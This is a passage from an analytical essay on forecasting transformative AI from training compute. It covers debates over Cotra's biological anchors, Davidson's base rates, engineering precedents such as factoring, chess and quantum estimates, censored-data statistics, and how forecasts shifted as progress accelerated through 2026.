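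Kokotajlo answered 90 per cent, and would have said 99 if he had not allowed for other people's disagreement and for unknown problems. He estimates that someone who answers 80 per cent should have a median forecast for transformative AI of around 2040, rather than Cotra's 2050. An answer of 90 per cent would make the median earlier still.

The five projects' chances of success are not independent, because a single obstacle could make two or more of them fail. The evolution and brain projects both need a blind search to find general intelligence among an enormous number of candidates. The game-player and the language model both need skills to keep growing with size far beyond anything tested in 2020. If each project had a 40 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 92 per cent of the time if the chances were independent, but shared obstacles make that figure lower. Kokotajlo was also unsure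 whether the engineering project would be a big deal.

Kokotajlo's 90 per cent is also high by the standard of Cotra's own anchors. Under the bell curves above, someone who put all her weight on the short-horizon anchor and held no probability in reserve would give 10^35 FLOP a 91 per cent chance of being enough. Kokotajlo did not use the anchors to reach his figure, and anyone who agrees with it has to believe either that long horizons hardly matter or that Cotra's list omits some good routes.

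### Does a project at 10^35 FLOP say anything about 10^29?

The forecast for the near future depends on how the probability is divided among the twelve orders of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^35, which Kokotajlo's answer doesn't specify. A published review of the post objected that the projects are evidence only about the scale at which they operate. The reviewer argued that showing how to make a product with 10^12 dollars is no reason to think anyone can make it with 10^6.

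Kokotajlo replied by asking what distribution the reviewer had in mind. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that twelve orders of magnitude are enough, and only a 20 per cent chance that six are, gives the seventh to the twelfth an average of 10 points each. If they keep 2 per cent for requirements above the evolution estimate, only 18 points remain for the next six orders, or 3 each. It is unclear why eleven orders should be so much likelier than thirteen, since nothing special happens at twelve, which is just the number Kokotajlo wrote about.

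The reviewer answered that if a trillion times more compute were not enough, something would have to be fundamentally wrong with the approach, and another factor of ten would be unlikely to help. That is a good reason for probability to drop after twelve orders of magnitude, with the remainder far up the tail, but it does not explain why probability should be so low before then. The two largest training runs in the thought experiment use 10^34 FLOP rather than 10^35, and Kokotajlo thought the case for ten or eleven orders was nearly as strong as the case for twelve. On this view, someone who is 80 per cent confident that twelve orders would be enough should give at least 50 per cent to nine and about 25 per cent to six.

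Kokotajlo also held that ruling out large requirements should raise the probability of all the smaller ones in proportion. Suppose someone thinks a planned bridge might take anything from 100 to a billion tonnes of steel, then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tonnes. If she rules out anything larger, she should spread that probability over all the smaller amounts, not concentrate it just below the record.

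Another participant in the discussion used two coins to show that this rule can fail. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If he learns that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and scaling up the other two chances would give 67 and 33 per cent. The right answer is 50 and 50, because the coins are independent. In the same way, the probability a forecaster gives to the next four orders of magnitude may depend on whether researchers find a clever new combination of methods. Learning that brute force works at twelve orders should then leave that probability roughly unchanged.

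The participants ended fairly close together. The critic agreed that the low orders of magnitude should gain some probability, though less than their proportional share. Kokotajlo agreed that the argument would be reasonable if brute force could only succeed at high orders, but thought it could succeed anywhere from the first order upwards.

On the faster estimate of algorithmic progress, developers have already covered the first six orders of magnitude, so this disagreement now matters less. If those six were not enough, someone who put 20 of the 80 points on them and 60 on the next six now gives the next six a 75 per cent chance. Someone who put 40 points on each gives the next six a 67 per cent chance.

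### Yudkowsky's case against biological comparisons

Cotra and Kokotajlo accept that the compute used by a brain or by evolution is a sensible place to start. Yudkowsky (2021) rejected this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue with a series of forecasters, each of whom tries to correct the mistake of the one before.

In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second and that a supercomputer would match it by about 2010. Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 2 × 10^16 and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it in 2023. Around 2006 someone online argued that AGI was far off because it would take as much computation as evolution had used to design the brain, about 10^43 operations. Cotra then used the computation needed to train a brain-sized network instead. Yudkowsky thinks changing the biological quantity doesn't fix the error, because an AI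 will use computation differently from a brain or evolution, so the amount they need tells us almost nothing about the amount an AI needs.

Yudkowsky makes an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody predicts that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He says people recognize that prediction as absurd only because they know something about how brains and chips use power. They know much less about how either would use computation to think, so comparing the two by compute seems more reasonable than it is.

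Yudkowsky divides the problem into three parts: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a usable graph. Cotra's model represented the growth of knowledge by halving the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky points out that, by that rule, researchers in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, which came a decade later, with 8 to 16 times its compute. In fact, they had no reliable way to train networks with many layers. The leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models because nobody knew how to use that much extra computing to make one better model.

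That test shows that a steady rate of algorithmic progress poorly describes periods when a new technique arrives, a weakness of effective compute that appeared earlier with reasoning models. It doesn't show that Cotra's distribution for 2020 algorithms was wrong, but it does suggest that forecasters should be wary of turning that distribution into dates decades ahead.

Yudkowsky also cites the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra's median as 2052, which fits the rule closely enough to be a concern.

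The historical record is weaker evidence than the essay makes it seem. When Yudkowsky wrote, Kurzweil's date was still two years away, Cotra's was three decades away, and the person with the 10^43 figure had not given a date. Only Moravec's forecast could already have failed, and some readers disputed the essay's account of it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Cotra on her report, read Moravec as expecting a suitable $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 one by 2030, with large effects from AI between those dates. Another reader found the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" in Moravec's book, which points to 2028.

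Yudkowsky did offer a way to use biology for people who insist on it. Evolution's total computation is what a search needs when the searcher knows nothing, and the computation of a single brain is roughly what intelligence needs when the builder knows a great deal. As people learn more, the requirement falls from the first figure towards the second, and the technique that trains neural networks has already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky did not reason this way himself, and called it a clever argument for people whose larger error he couldn't correct. The argument would favour putting more probability on the lower anchors each decade, by an amount he did not try to estimate.

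### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky thought most of the criticism wrongly treated the anchors as a prediction of how developers will build AI. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he defended them as bounds, arguing, as Cotra had in her report, that by the time developers can afford one route that works, someone will have taken that route or a cheaper one. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him but still found the method useful.

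He replied that computation, unlike energy use, has a track record. AI performance had improved steadily with computation, he argued. AI systems had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the scale of an insect's brain, and had started to succeed at vision and speech as their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of a person's. If all that were true of watts, and no better measure existed, he would want a forecast based on watts too. His argument is better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky is right that AI and brains using the same resource proves nothing by itself, but a regular relationship between that resource and ability is evidence, and researchers had found one for computation.

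Karnofsky was less impressed by Platt's law. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who used the same report and got 15 or less. He also thought Moravec had done well. In 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, so he thought Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was much closer than theirs.

The bounding argument works only if the route it describes would succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar would probably work, given decades of further innovation. This is their real disagreement, and no biological estimate could settle it.

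Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own position through an imagined opponent. If Cotra's route works, her dates are an upper bound and are probably too late. If it doesn't work, her dates set no bound, and he can't also claim that they are predictably too late. He admitted that the objection was partly fair, and separated his claim that the anchors provide very little information about timing from his own view, reached by other means, that Cotra's dates are too late.

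The bounding defence also creates a problem for Cotra's mixture. If every anchor is an upper bound, the true distribution lies at lower compute than the mixture by an unknown amount, and the weights no longer give the probability of any particular order of magnitude. Cotra still treated the result as a central estimate, because the model ignores delays, such as missing training data, safety testing and regulation, that would make AI arrive later. She expected the model to give too high a probability for years as early as 2025 and too low a probability for years like 2075, by when an entirely different route would probably have turned up. Nobody has shown that these errors cancel in the years between.

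### Did compute or ideas drive past progress?

In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman defended the focus on compute. He argued that forecasters should consider all three sources of past AI progress (computing power, research work and time) but give compute the most attention because it has changed the most. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, and studies that try to separate the contributions tend to find that hardware contributed more.

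Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this, asking whether any reasonable amount of extra compute could bring the chess-style search programs of earlier decades up to AlphaGo's level, or a 1960s chatbot up to GPT-3's. Mark Xu suggested that both views could be right if each algorithm has a range of scales in which more compute helps, with gains shrinking beyond it. Within the old algorithm's range, a new one may be worth only about a tenfold increase in compute. Its main contribution is that more compute keeps helping at scales where the old one has stalled.

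Chess experiments that Christiano commissioned show the pattern. With modern algorithms, a programmer could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the older programs barely improve no matter how much computing power they have.

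Chess is a single narrow game, but Christiano's two results bear on how to spread probability. If an algorithm has not yet stalled, the next few orders of magnitude of compute look promising, while an early stall makes a very large or infinite requirement more likely. Kosoy applied this to the anchors. If researchers can eventually find algorithms as good as biology's, the evolution estimate may hold as a bound whatever happens to today's methods. The neural network anchors depend on today's methods continuing to improve up to networks over a thousand times the size of GPT-3. Cotra assigns 75% of her probability to these anchors and the genome anchor, which uses the same rule for training data.

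## What do past engineering targets show?

Cotra's anchors all compare AI with something in biology. AI is also an engineering goal, and records of earlier attempts at ambitious goals show how long success took, how the finished product compared with its natural counterpart, and how much computation or equipment people had expected to need.

### How long ambitious goals take

Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that might produce AGI, counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, estimated before any failures. If it is 1/N, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + n) after n failed years, and there is a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years. The forecast depends more on N than on any other input. Since nobody had built AGI, Davidson estimated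 N from four reference classes, or sets of comparable cases.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, with a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten candidates, with fewer than 0.5 expected to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
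| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Half solved within about 117 years | About 1/170 | Least |

Taken at face value, a median of 75 years would give a first-trial probability of 1/76. Davidson's conservative estimate is a quarter of that, because all eleven technologies were successes, and looking only at successes makes their fields seem more promising than they were. That estimate implies a 25 per cent chance of AGI within a century of effort. The lower bound of 1/3000 implies a 3 per cent chance, and Davidson thought anything less was too pessimistic for a well-funded field whose goal experts consider possible.

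Technologies under development in 2020 can be used to test whether the method gives probabilities that are too high. If the same reasoning gave every ambitious project of the day a good chance of success, it would predict far more transformative inventions than anyone expects. If there are ten such projects and we expect fewer than 0.5 inventions from them per decade, each project's first-trial probability has to be below 1/100. If we expect fewer than 0.25, it has to be below 1/300.

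Davidson assumed that the chance of a society-transforming development in a given year is proportional to the technological progress made that year. This gave an annual chance of about 1/130 for any such development, so the chance of AGI in particular must be lower.

Davidson combined the four arguments by judgement and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of about 1/300, perhaps higher. If effort is counted from 1956, the central estimate implies a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, and the range implies 1.5 to 9 per cent. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from the individual figures by a factor of three or more. The central estimate matches the conservative reading of the most informative class, so a reader who thinks Davidson corrected too much or too little for the missing failures should adjust it.

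These figures are chances per year, but a forecast of compute needs chances per order of magnitude. When Davidson defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the compute of the largest training run, his central estimate of the chance by 2036 rose from 4 to 15 per cent, because compute was growing so quickly that those years would include many trials.

### What happened to the rate for mathematics

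The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project listed the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, noted when mathematicians had posed and solved each one, and updated the list in 2020 (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely, which means an open conjecture has about a 0.6 per cent (1/170) chance of being solved each year.

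An exponential curve implies that a conjecture open for two centuries is as likely to be solved next year as a new one. Under Davidson's rule, its yearly chance would have dropped from 1/170 to 1/370 over that time. Such a decline might not show up in the data, since people probably forget old conjectures that nobody solved. Bergal lists this among the biases in the data, along with the greater fame of especially hard problems.

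In 2026 AI systems began solving open problems far faster. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as solved within six months. The previous record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

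At 1/170 a year, we would expect about 0.3 solutions from a hundred open problems in six months. The actual number was about a hundred times higher. The old rate was reasonably well measured, since up to 31 solutions in 34 years is a little under one a year for every hundred problems, which is close to Bergal's figure. But it was the rate at which human mathematicians solved problems, and the data could not have shown how long it would last.

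Combining the old and new results does not give a useful base rate. The average from 1992 to late 2026 is nearly two solutions a year, which is too high for the earlier period and too low for the recent one. Using only the latest six months would overestimate the future rate. At that pace the remaining 68 problems would be solved in about a year, but AI systems have presumably solved the easier ones first.

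The number of serious attempts that fit into a year has increased enormously. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on a single day in October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), each took on average three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. A forecaster who had counted attempts, money or compute would have had a reason to expect a jump in results, but would still have needed to know how good the attempts were. This favours Davidson's version that counts growth in compute over the one that counts calendar years. The calendar version relies on fields staffed entirely by people, and will mislead in the same way if AI systems take over much of AI research.

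### Artefacts compared with nature

The eleven technologies provide no evidence about how much computation a brain-like machine should need, so Cotra drew on Paul Christiano's comparison of human-made artefacts with things that evolved to do the same job. The artefacts tended to be about 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse in energy use and about 3 to 5 orders worse in manufacturing cost. If AI is like other artefacts, developers should expect their networks to fall short of the brain by a similar margin.

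The results vary widely between cases. A dialysis machine is much less efficient than a kidney, but solar panels turn sunlight into usable energy more efficiently than leaves do. The result also depends on what is measured. Assembling human tissue from its building blocks takes only about a fifth of the total energy that goes into it, so counting the energy in the raw ingredients changes the manufacturing ratio by a factor of five. In arithmetic, a cheap calculator beats any brain. One critic of Cotra's report doubted that the gap between natural and artificial things is about the same in every field at a given time, and pointed out that it certainly isn't the same for every measure.

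David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem in 2026, in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. But the estimate relied on comparisons with natural systems such as kidneys and leaves, which aren't specific to 2020. Someone making the same comparison in 2000 or 2040 would have arrived at much the same number and taken it to describe the algorithms of that year.

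The date matters because Cotra's forecast subtracts algorithmic progress starting from the base year. If the shortfall of 2.5 orders of magnitude described the algorithms of 2000, it would have almost disappeared by 2020 at Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress. At Epoch AI's faster rate, it would have become a lead of seven orders of magnitude.

Schneider-Joseph is right about the kidneys and leaves, but Cotra did have some evidence specific to 2020. GPT-3 and AlphaStar learned 2 to 4 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, which agrees with the estimate of 2.5 orders. This gap would have been different in 2000. A forecaster who accepts the estimate should do so because of these AI systems, and should measure the gap again for each new base year.

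### Estimates made before anyone reached the target

In a few cases, people published an estimate of the resources a goal would need, and others later achieved the goal or at least revised the estimate. Three of these cases involve computation.

**Factoring.** In 1977 *Scientific American* challenged its readers to find the two prime factors of a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. The security of RSA, a new encryption method, depended on such problems being hard. Ron Rivest, one of its inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years, which is more than 10^30 operations even at only a million operations a second. In 1994 some 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 in about eight months, using roughly 5,000 MIPS-years (a MIPS-year is a million instructions a second for a year). That is about 1.6 × 10^17 instructions, at least twelve orders of magnitude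 below the estimate.

Most of that gap was probably avoidable. In their 1978 paper, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman tabulated how many operations factoring would take with the fastest method then known, Richard Schroeppel's recent algorithm. Their formula gives about 6 × 10^17 operations for RSA-129, which is within a factor of four of what the volunteers used if one operation counts as one instruction. The magazine figure must have assumed a much slower method or contained a mistake.

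For larger numbers, the 1978 table was too pessimistic. It estimated that factoring a 200-digit number would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations. A German team factored one in 2005 with the equivalent of about 75 years on a single 2.2 GHz processor, or 5 × 10^18 clock cycles, which is about 20,000 times less. The team used the number field sieve, a method from around 1990 whose advantage grows with the size of the number.

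Since then the method has stayed broadly the same and the estimates have been accurate. Factoring the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020 took about 2,700 years of work by a single processor core. The standard formula for the number field sieve implies about seven times as much for the 270-digit RSA-896, which was factored in 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The approximate compute required could have been calculated decades earlier because the algorithm was already known. The large errors come from algorithms that had not been invented when the estimate was made.

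**Qubits.** A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the size used to protect much internet traffic. Its basic units, physical qubits, make frequent errors, so hundreds or more must work together as one reliable unit. This error correction accounts for most of the physical qubits the machine would need.

Fowler, Mariantoni, Martinis and colleagues estimated in *Surface codes* (2012) that factoring a number of about 2048 bits would take roughly a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (2019). Gidney reduced it to less than a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), under the same hardware assumptions as the 2019 paper, including one error in every thousand operations.

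The 2025 reduction in qubits came from approximate arithmetic that needs fewer reliable qubits, denser storage for idle qubits, and a more efficient way to prepare the special states that the hardest operations consume. The running time rose from eight hours to just under a week. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million, so the improvement was mostly a way to do about the same amount of work on a smaller machine. An estimate of the qubits required can therefore fall twentyfold because researchers found a better trade-off between qubits and time. Total training FLOP leaves out similar trade-offs, such as the one between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it.

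Nobody has broken RSA-2048 with a quantum computer, so the estimates can't be checked against a real result. The estimated number of qubits required has fallen a thousandfold in thirteen years. A machine with a million qubits might run into engineering problems that none of these papers considered, and the true requirement could still be higher than the latest estimate.

**Chess.** Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games, so a machine examining one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose a perfect first move. A perfect player would certainly beat the world champion, so this is an upper limit on the computation needed to do so. It was a very poor guide to the amount actually needed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 while examining about 2 × 10^10 positions for each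 move. A forecaster in 1950 who had spread probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between a thousand positions and 10^120 would have given that amount about a 6 per cent chance of being enough. The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, because evolution was much less wasteful than the exhaustive search Shannon assumed, but it does show how far below a valid limit the answer can lie.

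Predictions of the date were wrong in the opposite direction. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The people who built Deep Blue had a better basis for their forecast, because programs' ratings had risen steadily as they searched faster. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), Hsu, Anantharaman, Campbell and colleagues planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second and thought it might beat the champion as early as 1992. Deep Blue won in 1997, five years later, while examining an average of about 126 million positions a second, an eighth of the planned speed.

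The speed came late because designing and building the chips took longer than planned. Speed alone was also not enough. An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, and for the rematch the team redesigned the chip to recognise more features of a position and worked with grandmasters on how to weigh them. The 1990 extrapolation was right about compute to within a factor of ten, seven years ahead. This is better than any other estimate here of a target that nobody had a proven method of reaching. The extrapolation benefited from a regular relationship between search speed and playing strength, measured on machines only about a thousand times slower.

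The compute required kept falling after the target was met. In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires, playing at close to Kasparov's level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second on a mobile phone. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests the requirement fell more than a thousandfold in twelve years.

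### Counting the targets nobody has reached

Early estimates of the compute needed for factoring and chess were too high, in some cases by many orders of magnitude. This doesn't mean that AI forecasters should usually expect requirements below their estimates, because the comparison includes only targets that someone has reached. A target that turns out to be much harder than expected has no final figure to compare with the estimate.

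In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the United Nations' first conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies power to a grid. A study of how long technologies take to develop should include fusion power, but it has no development time to record yet.

Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that only a lower limit on the value is known, as when a survival study ends while some patients are still alive. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Bergal used to account for unsolved conjectures. Each time a target is met, the estimator counts the targets that were still unmet and being pursued after that much effort, and lowers the estimated share still unmet by the fraction of them met at that point. An unmet target is counted up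 to the amount of effort spent on it so far and then drops out.

In this illustrative example, a field has ten targets. Researchers reached six of them, after 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90 years. The other four are still unmet after 25, 40, 70 and 100 years of work.

| Years of effort | Targets still open just before | Share not yet reached after this success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 9 | 80% |
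| 30 | 7 | 69% |
| 50 | 5 | 55% |
| 60 | 4 | 41% |
| 90 | 2 | 21% |

The six targets that were met took a median of 40 years, and none took more than 90. With the unmet targets included, the estimated median is 60 years, and 21 per cent of targets take more than 90. This estimate assumes that a target still unmet after 40 years is no harder than the others that have lasted as long. If people abandon targets that look hopeless, the estimate is still too optimistic.

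The same reasoning can test Davidson's correction for selection. Six of the eleven successful technologies took 75 years or less. If researchers had also pursued eleven comparable targets for more than 75 years without success, the share reached within 75 years would be 6 out of 22, or 27 per cent, and the first-trial probability would be about 1/200. The central estimate of 1/300 implies a 20 per cent chance within 75 years, which corresponds to 19 unmet targets. Nobody has listed these targets, but 19 is not an unreasonable number, and a forecaster who could name only five would have reason to use a higher probability.

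The Kaplan–Meier estimator cannot describe what lies beyond the longest attempt. In the example, it stops at 100 years. To go further, a forecaster has to assume a shape for the tail, and for compute the power law described earlier is the simplest to fit. Its exponent is

α = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/mᵢ),

where k is the number of targets reached, mᵢ is the compute at which serious attempts on target i began, and xᵢ is the most compute anyone has spent on it, whether or not that was enough. The sum covers every target, including the unmet ones.

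In a hypothetical set of ten targets, six were met after two orders of magnitude of scaling each, and four remain unmet after five orders each. The successes alone total 12 orders, which gives α = 0.22 and a 39 per cent chance that each further order is enough. Including the failures raises the total to 32 orders and lowers α to 0.08 and the chance to 17 per cent. Transformative AI would be one of the unmet targets in such a list.

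Records that include failures are rare, but one now exists for mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems to produce the 372 results, and 63 per cent of those results solve the problem completely. About 94 per cent of the problems were therefore not fully solved, and the compute they require is either larger than for the solved ones or unlimited. Counting only the successes would give a misleading estimate of about three hours of compute for a hard problem in mathematics. OpenAI obtained one of its biggest results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, outside its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours.

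Researchers can also avoid the bias by using a list made before the outcomes were known. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted solutions only to problems on established lists, such as the mathematician Stephen Smale's list and Ben Green's 100 open problems. By mid-August AI had helped solve three of them. METR called the measure crude, and the pace rose sharply in the following months, but nobody could have chosen those problems because AI had solved them. Forecasters have no such list for engineering targets and the compute they needed.

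### How far costs overrun

Budgets offer a larger sample than technological breakthroughs, because organisations estimate the cost of thousands of projects in advance and record what they spend. Flyvbjerg, Budzier, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 5,392 IT projects and found that the overruns follow a power law. Most projects went over by a little, and the few enormous overruns were still far more common than a bell curve would predict. They suggested this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one forces changes in others, which cause further faults. In a computer simulation, such chain reactions produced a heavy tail.

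Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023) report in *How Big Things Get Done* that about 18 per cent of IT projects fall in that tail, overrunning their budgets by at least 50 per cent. The average overrun among these projects was 447 per cent, or a final cost of about five and a half times the budget. If their final costs follow an exact power law starting at 1.5 times the budget, the tail exponent α is about 1.4, and roughly one IT project in 75 would cost more than ten times its budget.

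This tail is heavy for project management but thin for AI forecasting. An α of 1.4 implies a finite mean. It also implies that if a given budget is not enough, one ten times larger has a 96 per cent chance of being enough. For compute, the power laws used earlier put the equivalent chance at only 8 to 20 per cent.

People who budget for IT projects have usually built something similar before, and their estimates are off by a factor of five in bad cases. Estimates of the compute for AI start from biological comparisons that disagree by thirteen orders of magnitude, so the IT figures are best read as a minimum for the uncertainty about AI. If IT costs have a power-law tail even where the method is known and thousands of precedents exist, a forecaster has little reason to give a thinner tail to a target that nobody has reached. The recorded tail probably also understates the true one, since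 a project cancelled halfway never has a final cost.

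## How have the forecasts fared against observed progress?

Most people who forecast AI from compute in the early 2020s have since moved their dates earlier, some by more than a decade. Effective compute grew far faster than they expected, and that error is now easy to measure. Nobody can yet say whether they also misjudged how much compute advanced AI requires.

### How the dates moved

Forecasts of this kind have moved both later and earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

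Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050 when she published her report, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022. Davidson's 2023 model kept her method of estimating the compute required but added a feedback loop, in which AI takes over part of the research that improves AI. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and got about 2030.

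The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has several times in 2026 revised its dates for two milestones on the way to transformative AI. The first, an automated coder, arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers and no AI.

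| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Target | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| 2023 | Davidson | AGI | 2043 |
| 2025 | Crox | Automation of the whole economy | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | around the end of 2028 |
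| November 2026 | All six authors at the AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The dates do not form a single series, since an automated coder could arrive well before AI transforms the economy.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April revision. METR had improved its measurements of time horizons and tested new models, and Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. After being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an automated coder would need, measured at 80 per cent success, from three years of work to one. At a four-month doubling time, that cut brings the forecast forward by about six months, so roughly a third of the revision came from a changed opinion about what an automated coder needs.

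In August the group changed how it estimates that requirement. It had relied only on time horizons, and it was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, so if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the first doubling takes them to 2 times and the second to 3 times. Their dates hardly changed, though they felt more confident in them.

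In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put AI progress at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. This covered only the measures they could count, and they raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July. The larger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of the group's own scenario. All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

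In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI agents would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) reported these estimates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and thought her forecast already looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is noisy, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long.

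### How far off the growth rates were

Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's forecast. Alexander found that both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation. Both forecasts left out the growing length of training runs and assumed that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, while the measured rate was threefold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold.

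The verdict on spending is generous to Cotra, who forecast that it would double every two years after 2025, or grow 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI measures 2.6-fold growth. Alexander's summary also mistakenly says that Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, which is the measured growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's assumptions multiply to about 2.5-fold, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's model. Crox rounds the measured rate of total growth to 12-fold. The forecasts of annual growth were therefore too low by a factor of more than four, not three.

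Superforecasters did worse on the same question. The supply forecasts they gave the Forecasting Research Institute cut Cotra's chance of transformative AI by 2070 to about 35 per cent, from the roughly 60 per cent implied by her published figures for 2050 and 2100. They must have expected even slower growth than she did, and her forecast was already too low.

### Why the ImageNet figure misled

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. They retrained leading networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's 2012 performance. The 2019 network did this with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain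 per year.

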